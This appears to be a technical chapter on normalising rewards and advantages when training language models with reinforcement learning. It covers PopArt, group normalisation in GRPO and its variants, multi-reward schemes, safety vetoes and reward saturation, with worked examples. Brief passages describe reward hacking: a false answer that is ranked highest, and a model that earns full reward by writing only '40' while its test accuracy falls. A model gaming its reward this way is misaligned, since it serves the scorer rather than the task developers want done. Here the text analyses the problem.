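Normalising the targets creates a new problem for the value network. If one very large return changes m and s after the network has learned to predict normalised returns, the same output stands for a different return, so predictions that were correct become wrong for every input.

PopArt, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, prevents this. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Let h be the output of the network's last hidden layer, and W and b the weights and bias of the final layer. The network computes a normalised prediction Wh + b, and the prediction in the original unit is s(Wh + b) + m. Whenever the statistics change from m and s to m' and s', PopArt also changes the final layer:

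W' = (s/s')W

b' = (s b + m − m')/s'

Substituting these into the new prediction s'(W'h + b') + m' gives sWh + sb + m, which is the old prediction. For example, let Wh = 2, b = 0.5, m = 0 and s = 1, so the prediction is 2.5. If the statistics then change to m' = 10 and s' = 5, W'h is 0.4 and b' is (0.5 − 10)/5 = −1.9, so the normalised prediction is −1.5. In the original units, this is 5 × (−1.5) + 10 = 2.5, as before. Without the correction, the prediction would have jumped to 5 × 2.5 + 10 = 22.5.

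The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step. If the new target is 12, its normalised value is 0.4, and the network learns from an error of 1.9 instead of the raw error of 9.5.

PopArt assumes that the old predictions were right and only the unit has changed. This is reasonable when the scorer is fixed and the policy has merely discovered larger rewards, since the familiar situations are worth what they were worth before. It is wrong when the scorer itself has changed. Suppose a new reward model returns three times the old score plus 4. An answer with a predicted score of 2.5 should now have a prediction of 11.5, and PopArt would carefully preserve the outdated 2.5. In this case the better course is to set m' = 4 and s' = 3 and leave W and b alone, which gives 3 × 2.5 + 4 = 11.5 at once. The fixed-answer test can supply both numbers, from the intercept and slope of its line. (With a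 reward at every step, the offset also accumulates over the rest of the episode, so this shortcut is only exact when each answer gets one reward.)

### Evidence on PopArt

A small experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues isolates the benefit of preserving outputs. A network learned to convert binary numbers to integers. Almost all the examples were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size because of the large examples, so it learned little between them. Normalisation alone allowed a step size ten times larger, but each large example spoiled the predictions for the small ones. PopArt used the same larger step size and had much lower errors. It also worked best with a tracking rate of about 0.3, compared with 0.0001 for normalisation alone, so it could adjust to a large target almost immediately.

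"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested PopArt on 57 Atari games, training a separate agent for each. PopArt with raw rewards narrowed the range of typical gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude. It scored at least as well as reward clipping on 32 games. On a scale where 100 is human performance, the median difference was +0.4 percentage points and the mean difference was +34. The two methods performed roughly equally overall, with a few very large gains pulling up the mean. The experiment supports the paper's aim of removing clipping without losing performance.

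The agents also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that short horizons are part of the reason, since both agents considered only about the next dozen seconds. An agent that does not look far enough ahead can therefore score worse when trained on the true reward than on a distorted one.

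The results are much stronger when one network learns many tasks. Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 games, with separate statistics and a separate value output for each game. They also used the statistics to scale the policy's updates. The table shows the median score across games, where 100 per cent is human performance.

| Training rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
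| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Raw | 0.3% | 107.0% |

(The paper's text gives 101 per cent for the last figure.) Without PopArt, the agent trained on raw rewards learned nothing on at least half the games. On 30 tasks in a three-dimensional environment, PopArt raised the average score from 60.6 to 73.5 per cent. An agent with the extra value outputs but without the normalisation did slightly worse than the original, so the extra outputs do not explain the gains.

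This fits the earlier finding that Adam can cancel a factor common to the whole loss but cannot balance tasks that share a network. It also suggests that running statistics would be most useful for language models in runs that mix tasks with very different reward scales, though this is an extrapolation from games. GRPO has no value network, so PopArt's correction of the final layer has no role there.

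Schaul and colleagues later compared PopArt with their own return-based scaling in the agent that learned ten value functions at once. PopArt did almost as well on most measures but had a far lower median score. On the game Asterix, its performance collapsed repeatedly. The game's six-digit score counter resets to zero at a million, and the agent receives this as a reward of minus one million. Each time this happened, PopArt's statistics jumped and the learning updates became unstable.

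*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports the other experiment. It used Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. The learning algorithm was advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a value network together. Each setting had 12 runs. In the table, a score of 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

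| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fully restored the agent's performance when rewards were too large, but slightly reduced it when the scale was already right. It did not help when rewards were too small, although in principle it should correct both problems in the same way.

One possible cause is that the running standard deviation rises much faster than it falls. If the statistics start at m = 0 and v = 1, with a tracking rate of 0.0003, a single target of 1,000 raises s from 1 to about 17. From the same start, if the targets are around 0.001, v shrinks by only 0.03 per cent per update and takes about 46,000 updates to reach the right size. Luo's runs lasted 2,000 iterations. Whether this explains the result depends on the starting values and the tracking rate in those runs. An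 easy check would be to set the initial statistics from a first batch of returns.

Small rewards can also harm a value network directly. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, studied networks of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. They argue that when the targets shrink, training lowers the units' biases to reduce the outputs, and some units end up outputting zero for every input. In simulated robot tasks, A2C had more of these inactive units when rewards were multiplied by 0.5 than when they were larger, and it failed to reach a good solution. Lowering the learning rate left fewer units inactive, so for a value network, reducing the rewards is not equivalent to taking smaller training steps.

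Luo's other results suggest that an agent can still learn from tiny rewards. Disco103, an update rule found by automated search, keeps an internal memory and several running averages throughout training. It scored 0.83 on Catch with rewards multiplied by 0.001. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every iteration, or held the running averages fixed, the score fell to about 0.005.

### Return-based scaling and non-linear transforms

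Return-based scaling needs no tracking rate. It leaves the value network's targets in their original unit and divides each prediction error by

σ = √(Var[R] + Var[γ] · E[G²])

where R is the reward at a step, G is the return and γ is the discount factor. The variance of γ is above zero even when the discount is constant, because Schaul and colleagues count γ as zero on the last step of an episode. They derive the formula as an approximation to the typical size of the error early in training, on the assumption that rewards, values and changes in value are roughly independent.

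The second term covers cases that the spread of the rewards alone would miss. If episodes last 100 steps, without discounting, and only the last step gives a reward, of 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.10 and σ is 0.14. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step leaves the standard deviation at 0.10, but the returns become much larger and depend on how much of the episode remains, so σ rises to 0.67.

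Schaul and colleagues advise against dividing the prediction errors by their measured standard deviation. The errors shrink as the value network improves, so dividing by an ever smaller number magnifies the remaining noise.

Computing the statistics from all the data the agent has ever seen kept learning stable on Asterix, but it would be a handicap after a change of scorer. If a reward model's scale changes after a million updates, an average over the whole run takes another million to get halfway to the new value. A long averaging window suits runs with rare extreme rewards, while runs with frequent changes of scorer need a short window or statistics that are reset at each change.

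Non-linear transforms avoid running statistics altogether. Pohlen and colleagues train the value network on h(z) instead of the value z, with

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The function turns a value of 25 into 4.3 and a value of 1,600 into 55, so a ratio of 64 to 1 shrinks to about 13 to 1. Unlike clipping, it keeps larger values larger. Pohlen and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged when the environment is deterministic.

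When outcomes are random, the transform h can change which action is best. For example, an even chance of 0 or 100 points is worth 50 on average, more than a certain 40. But h(40) is 5.8, while the average of h(0) and h(100) is 5.0, so an agent trained on transformed values prefers the certain 40. An agent trained with this transform beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, but it also learned from human demonstrations and had an extra loss for stability, so the result is weak evidence for the transform by itself.

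### A drift controller for language models

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, track the balance between several components of a learned reward, whereas the methods so far track the size of a single number. Their scorer compares answers along three learned dimensions, which they describe as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. An answer's score on each dimension is its average result against the other answers in its group of eight, and always lies between −1 and 1. The scorer stays frozen, so any drift comes from the policy.

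To measure drift, the program divides the variance of the scores on each of the three dimensions by the total variance across all three. This gives a profile of three shares that add up to one. The drift D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current profile from the profile at the start of training. If the shares start equal and one dimension grows to 60 per cent while the others fall to 20 per cent each, D is 0.15. At 70, 15 and 15 per cent, it is 0.28.

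Whenever D exceeds 0.2, a controller multiplies the weight of each dimension by the square root of the ratio of its starting share to its current share, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. With shares of 70, 15 and 15 per cent, the first correction changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty coefficient β by 1.5, up to a maximum of twenty times its starting value. Once D is back below 0.2, the weights and β gradually return to normal.

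Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for five epochs (passes through the prompts), with scorers of 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Scorer | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2B | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
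| 8B | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8B | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, the win rate peaked at the second epoch and then fell by 9.35 points with the smaller scorer and 8.10 with the larger. The win rate stayed within a point of its peak when the controller was used, and by the fifth epoch it was 10.91 points higher than without the controller for the smaller scorer and 8.65 points higher for the larger.

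The benefit in long runs looks real, but the explanation is less certain. At the second epoch, the run with the larger scorer did almost 2 points better without the controller. At the third, the runs without it ended with drifts of 0.18 and 0.11, both below the threshold of 0.2, yet the runs with the controller already did almost 4 points better. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier in those runs and come back down, but the published figures only cover the end of each run. The controller also changes the weights and strengthens the KL penalty at the same time. No experiment separates these effects, and the stronger penalty could slow the decline by itself.

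The choice of threshold also matters. With the larger scorer and three epochs, a threshold of 0.05 gave a win rate of 52.44, slightly below the 52.84 with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that a policy may legitimately vary more on one dimension than another, and that correcting too early suppresses real improvement. The measure D cannot distinguish legitimate variation from exploitation, because it depends only on the shares of variance. D stays at zero if all three variances shrink by the same factor, or if the scorer prefers the wrong answers on every dimension but the shares do not change.

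### Units and rankings

Subtracting a running mean m from each reward and dividing by a running standard deviation s preserves every ranking, even a wrong one. If s is positive, (r(A) − m)/s is greater than (r(B) − m)/s exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). In the reward-hacking column of the ice example, the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 4, and the false answer D has the highest. Normalising puts the scores on a standard scale, as 0.17, −0.51, −1.18 and 1.52, but the update still favours D.

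Non-linear transforms that always increase also cannot change the ranking of answers when applied to the score of a whole answer. Changing the weights of several components, as the controller of Umer and colleagues does, can change the ranking, but this helps only if some of the components rank the answers correctly. If the ranking of the saved answers in the fixed-answer test gets worse, no choice of m and s will repair the reward, and the scorer needs new training data or a better rubric.

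## Normalising rewards within a group of answers

Running statistics apply the same offset and scale to every prompt, and they take time to adjust after a change. GRPO instead computes a new mean and standard deviation for each group of answers to one prompt. This immediately removes drift in the offset and scale of rewards, even when the drift differs from prompt to prompt. But it also removes the size of the differences between answers, so a group with nearly equal rewards can change the policy as much as a group with large differences in quality.

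### The group advantage

For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the scorer multiplies every reward on this prompt by a positive number a and adds c. The mean becomes aμ + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the advantage is

[(a r_i + c) − (aμ + c)]/(aσ) = (r_i − μ)/σ

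which is the same as before. Both a and c can be different for every prompt. Group normalisation therefore cancels the prompt offsets that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, along with any scale peculiar to a prompt. In the ice example, the early, drift and saturation columns all give answers A to D the same advantages: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Like running statistics, group normalisation cannot repair the miscalibration or reward-hacking columns.

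With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many answers are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, μ is 0.125 and σ is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong answer has −0.38. If four are correct, μ and σ are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, σ is zero and every advantage is zero. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance, which makes nonzero advantages for eight answers about 6 per cent smaller.

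### The dispute over difficulty

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by σ. When nearly all the answers to a question pass or nearly all fail, σ is small, so dividing by it gives the question more weight. They call this a "question-level difficulty bias". Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses r_i − μ alone as the advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and the others get −0.125. If four are correct, the correct answers get 0.5 and the others get −0.5.

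*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the objection more strongly, claiming that GRPO gives heavy weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. The largest single advantage is indeed greater on almost decided prompts, but an update adds up the contributions of all eight answers. The absolute advantages sum to 5.3 when one answer is correct and to 8 when four are.

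Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the total exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. Each answer contributes a direction, ∇ log π(y | x), multiplied by its advantage. The correct answers make up a fraction μ of the group and have an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, so together they contribute μ(1 − μ)/σ times their average direction. Since σ² = μ(1 − μ), this factor is simply σ. The wrong answers contribute −σ times their average direction, so

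update = σ × (average direction of correct answers − average direction of wrong answers)

Without the division, the factor is σ².

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

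The factor is largest for an even split under both methods. With the division, it is 1.5 times the factor for a 7–1 split, and without the division, it is 2.3 times.

Bay and Yearick go further and call σ the size of the update. That holds for their simplest case, a policy with one adjustable number per prompt, where the difference between the two average directions always has a length of 1. In a large network the length can vary. An average over one correct answer is noisier than an average over four, and noise tends to make the average direction longer. If the eight answers change the parameters in unrelated directions and by equal amounts before weighting, the sum of the squared advantages determines the length of the update. Dividing by σ makes this sum equal G, so every mixed group moves the parameters equally far. Real networks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

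The division also changes what training maximises. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. In large groups, the update without division raises the average of p over all prompts. With division by √(p(1 − p)), it raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. A gain of one percentage point then counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate as on one with a 50 per cent rate. This weighting is a bias if developers want the highest average accuracy, but it may suit them if they mainly want progress on hard prompts.

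With groups of eight the effect is weaker, because a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate usually produces a uniform group. Bay and Yearick calculate that such a prompt gets, on average, only 54 per cent of the update it would get in a large group, while a prompt with a 50 per cent rate gets 93 per cent. The easier prompt's average factor is then about 4 times the harder one's with the division and 5.3 times without it. So the division raises the hard prompt's relative weight by about a third, compared with a factor of 2.3 in large groups.

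Experiments have not settled which objective works better. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But each simulated prompt had its own adjustable number, so progress on one could not affect the others, whereas in a language model it can. In favour of Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 43.3 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. But their method also removes a second division, by the length of the answer, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers, so the score reflects both changes.

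*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns only mixed groups. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, mixed groups of eight have an average success rate of 15 per cent. The group mean is then too high as a baseline, and correct answers get too little credit. The paper shows that dividing by σ rescales this error without removing it. Dr. GRPO's average update still points in the right direction, however. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean gives, on average, (G − 1)/G times an unbiased advantage, as long as the average includes uniform groups, where every advantage is zero.

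The division has another effect when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for diverse answers. The division shifted the probabilities at which the policy settled by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

### Near ties and noise

If three answers score 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501, their standard deviation is 0.0008 and their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between their scores.

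Enlarging small score differences is useful if the scorer ranks near ties correctly. In the saturation column of the ice example, where A scores 3.03 and B 3.01, the division lets the policy learn as fast as it did early in training. Without it, the policy hardly moves. But if a judge's score for the same answer varies between readings with a standard deviation of 0.05, the judge puts A above B only 61 per cent of the time, and the advantages are still full-sized. Some of the noise averages out over many groups, but each update is much less reliable than its size suggests.

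Programs usually add a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing by zero. An ε of 0.0001 reduces the advantage of 1.22 only to 1.09. An ε of 0.05, about the size of the judge's noise, reduces it to 0.02. Choosing ε from repeated scores of the same answer would also shrink advantages caused by noise, but it would weaken any real differences of that size too.

Exact checkers do not produce near ties, since the smallest non-zero σ for eight rewards of 0 or 1 is 0.33. But a checker's mistake can still have a large effect. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group.

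Group normalisation also changes the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. In the earlier example of two answers with equal reference probabilities, a β of 0.5 and a score gap of 1 gave the better answer a probability of 88 per cent. When rewards are divided by the standard deviation in groups of eight, the policy settles at log-odds of about √7/β, or 5.3, which gives the better answer a probability of 99.5 per cent. This result does not depend on the score gap, so the probability would be the same if the scores differed by 0.01.

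Another option is to replace the scores with ranks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients, using rewards that often tied at zero. They objected that, with standardised scores, one unusual reward gives all the tied answers a negative advantage. Their centred rank places the lowest answer at −1 and the highest at 1, and tied answers share their average rank. With seven rewards of 0 and one of 1, the tied answers get −0.14 instead of −0.38, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Replacing standardised scores with centred ranks raised care quality from 0.74 to 0.77 on their scale of 0 to 1. Ranks do not help with near ties, since rewards of 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 become −1, 0 and 1.

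### Measuring the spread over a group or a batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains the near-tied group and another whose answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the advantage of the best answer in each group.

| Method | Best answer scores 0.501 | Best answer scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean only | 0.001 | 0.30 |
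| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Also divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.006 | 1.73 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues note that normalising over the batch was the usual practice in reinforcement learning. This divides every advantage by the same number, so it does not change the relative weight of prompts, and the Adam optimiser cancels much of its effect.

A batch also gives a steadier estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the estimate is typically off by about 27 per cent with 8 answers and about 3 per cent with 512. This error randomly changes how much weight each group gets.

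Dividing by the batch's σ does not correct for reward scales that differ between prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores four times as widely on arithmetic as on writing, arithmetic gets advantages four times as large for the same differences in quality. Dividing by the group's σ is therefore better when spreads differ because of arbitrary units, and dividing by the batch's σ is better when they reflect real differences in quality. Both methods have the noise problem when every group in the batch is nearly tied.

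### Several rewards added together

When a run combines several rewards, such as for correctness, format and length, the usual procedure adds them for each answer and then normalises the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose each prompt has two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −1 and 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second answer has earned both rewards. (The paper gives 0.71 in place of 1 because it divides by G − 1 when calculating the standard deviation.) Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and −1 and 1 in the second. However, a correct but badly formatted answer would still be treated the same as a wrong but well formatted one, since both have a total of 1.

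Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group.
2. Add the resulting advantages for each answer, with weights if desired.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

After the second step in the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and 1, because the answers tie on one reward, which then contributes nothing. Totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and 2.

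The paper's other example does not support its claim that GDPO gives a signal where GRPO gives none. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. GDPO gives none either, because the normalised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, which cancel when added. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals are equal.

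A small change to the example shows a benefit of GDPO. If the third answer's second reward is 1.01, the totals become 1, 1 and 1.01, and GRPO enlarges the difference of 0.01 into advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Under GDPO, the advantages remain zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: when rewards conflict, the spread of their sum can shrink towards zero and magnify noise.

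If designers have chosen the reward weights carefully, two answers with the same total are equally good, and the optimiser should treat them alike. GDPO replaces the chosen relative weights with ones that depend on how much each reward varies within a group. A reward that hardly varies gets the same strength as one that clearly separates good answers from bad. The batch step cannot undo this, because it comes after the rewards are added.

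### Experiments with separate normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained language models to call external tools. A format reward was 0 or 1, and a correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They averaged five runs per method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
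| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0 per cent result is striking evidence against simply dropping the division. The wider range of the correctness reward cannot explain it alone, because GRPO used the same sum and still learned the format. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows AIME results as percentages.

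| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training, in exchange for much shorter answers. On several easier benchmarks, GRPO was slightly more accurate with the two larger models.

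Changing the reward weights did not reliably change what the model prioritised. Halving the weight of the length reward barely affected how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above the untrained model, with 12.3 per cent of answers too long. GRPO reached 53.3 per cent, with 29.2 per cent too long. The rule raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than GDPO's 2.9-point lead over GRPO under the original reward.

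The batch step also seems to matter, since some runs without it failed to converge.

Other groups have also found benefits from separate normalisation. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, with separate rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. On DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with separate normalisation and 38.0 after training with the rewards summed before normalisation. The comparison used only one model and weighted the rewards equally, so tuning the weights might have helped the summed version. In visual reasoning experiments by Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, GDPO gave about 2 per cent higher accuracy on average than GRPO.

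### Safety as one reward among several

If safety is one of the rewards, high scores on the others can outweigh a violation. Normalising each reward separately also makes the penalty depend on how common violations are in the group. Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0. In a group of eight, an unsafe answer has a safety advantage of −2.65 if it is the only unsafe one, −1 if half are unsafe and −0.38 if seven are. If it also has an advantage of 1 on each of two other rewards, its totals in these three cases are −0.65, 1 and 1.62. In the last two cases, training would make the violation more likely, so the problem is worse on prompts where violations are already frequent.

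Song and colleagues argue that no amount of progress on the task should compensate for a safety failure, so they replace the safety term in the sum with a veto. If a judge finds a violation anywhere in a dialogue, the program replaces the advantage of every turn with a fixed negative value, −λ. The other five rewards each contribute between −1 and 1, so λ must exceed 5 to guarantee that an unsafe dialogue ranks below a safe one. The veto also penalises violations when every dialogue in the group has one, a case in which normalisation gives no signal.

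In their tests, 11.5 per cent of dialogues had violations after GRPO training and 7.6 per cent after GDPO. Adding only the veto to GDPO lowered the rate to 2.8 per cent and reduced care quality from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method, which also used centred ranks and rewards for each turn, had a rate of 2.1 per cent and a quality score of 0.82. Most of the improvement in safety therefore came from the veto. The patients were simulated and the judge was a language model, and the veto can act only on violations that the judge detects.

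### A reward factor that varied by answer

Some designers multiply rewards instead of adding them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO to find the files relevant to a software problem. To discourage unnecessary searching, the first version multiplied the task score by

1/max(1, c/4)

where c is the average number of tool calls per turn. The policy drifted much further from its reference than in the second version, which multiplied the advantage by a different factor after normalisation. By about step 900, the KL divergence was 0.31 in the first run and 0.09 in the second.

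This factor differed between answers and could change their ranking, whereas a factor shared by the whole group would have cancelled in the normalisation. For example, an answer with a task score of 0.6 and 8 calls per turn would get a reward of 0.30, while one with a task score of 0.4 and 4 calls per turn would get 0.40. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the drift to distorted advantages, and conclude that an efficiency signal should be included in the advantage rather than the reward.

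The experiment does not establish this, because the two versions also encourage different behaviour. The second multiplies each advantage by √min(c/4, 1), which weakens the updates from answers with few tool calls but does not discourage making many calls. To isolate the effect of position, both runs would have had to use the same factor.

A larger KL divergence is also not harmful in itself. Gradient size stayed bounded in every run, and the first version found files slightly more accurately than the second (0.562 against 0.526). The second version had its own fault, which was that its answers grew from about 400 tokens to a peak of around 2,000. A third version kept the second's factor but dropped a reward for identifying line numbers. Its divergence was 0.15, higher than the second version's, yet it was the most accurate of the three and had the shortest searches.

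## Saturation: when likely answers receive the same reward

Group normalisation can enlarge a small difference between rewards, but when every answer in a group receives the same reward, all the advantages are still zero. These zeros look the same in the training log regardless of what caused the tie.

Likely answers may receive the same reward because the policy has mastered the task and nearly all its answers are good, or because it fails the task every time. The answers may also differ in quality without the scorer registering it. The policy has nothing left to learn from the task only in the first case.

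### Mastery, failure and blunt scorers

Eight correct answers out of eight are weak evidence of mastery. A policy with a success rate of 90 per cent gets all eight right 43 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 69 per cent does so about one time in twenty. Likewise, eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31 per cent. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) therefore treats eight failed attempts only as a sign that success is unlikely. Larger samples give a better estimate. After 512 correct answers in a row, a success rate below about 99.4 per cent would be surprising.

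A policy that has mastered a prompt usually keeps the ability for a while. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, followed individual prompts while models learned to call external tools. When every answer to a prompt earned the maximum reward in one epoch, the chance of this happening again in the next was above 80 per cent for single requests and above 90 per cent for longer conversations. But as the policy changed, prompts moved in and out of the state where all answers receive the same reward, so sorting them only once, before training, is unreliable.

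When a policy fails every attempt at a task, it has no successful answer of its own to reinforce, which *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls "exploration stagnation". The policy may still be able to solve the task. *P^2O* (2026) froze a policy after its first epoch and sampled six answers to each of its hard problems with the plain prompt, then six more with extra instructions. On problems where all six plain answers had failed, rewards differed again once the instructions were added. Some of this recovery would have happened without them. For example, a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of failing six times in a row, and a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next six attempts. But the policy's parameters had not changed, so any success was already within its abilities.

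A program that checks only the final answer does not measure how much of the solution is right. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to judge each step in a trained model's solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. It judged 6.6 per cent of the steps wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 51.5 per cent of the steps right in solutions with a wrong one. The judge will have made some mistakes, but the second figure is large. A group of eight failed solutions may include one that went wrong only in its last line, and the checker gives it the same zero as a solution that is wrong throughout.

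A model can earn full reward in training while getting worse at other problems. "Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty" describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a single geometry problem, for which it could earn the reward by writing only the number 40. Over 58 steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *AAPO* that uniformly high rewards may mean that the policy does well only on a narrow category of questions.

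More samples can distinguish rare success from none, and a hint can show whether a failed task is beyond the model's ability. Neither helps when the scorer gives the same reward to answers of different quality. In that case, someone has to read some of the tied answers or score them on a finer scale.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical account of saturation for learned rewards. For a prompt x, they define the reward variance as

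Var[r] = E[(r(x, y) − μ)²]

where the answers y come from the current policy and μ is their average reward. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It therefore measures how far apart the scorer places the answers that the policy is likely to give.

In the ice example, the variance is 1.25 early in training and 0.0005 in the saturation column. The variance can also fall while the scorer stays the same. If the policy learns to give answer A 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the accurate scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have a variance of 0.14.

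The variance limits how fast the policy can improve. Take a policy that stores one adjustable number per answer, as in that example. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the number for answer y is π(y)(r(y) − μ), so the squared length of the gradient is

Σ π(y)² (r(y) − μ)² ≤ Σ π(y)(r(y) − μ)² = Var[r]

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1, so the gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward. When the reward's variance is low, a small change to the policy's parameters in any direction barely changes the average reward.

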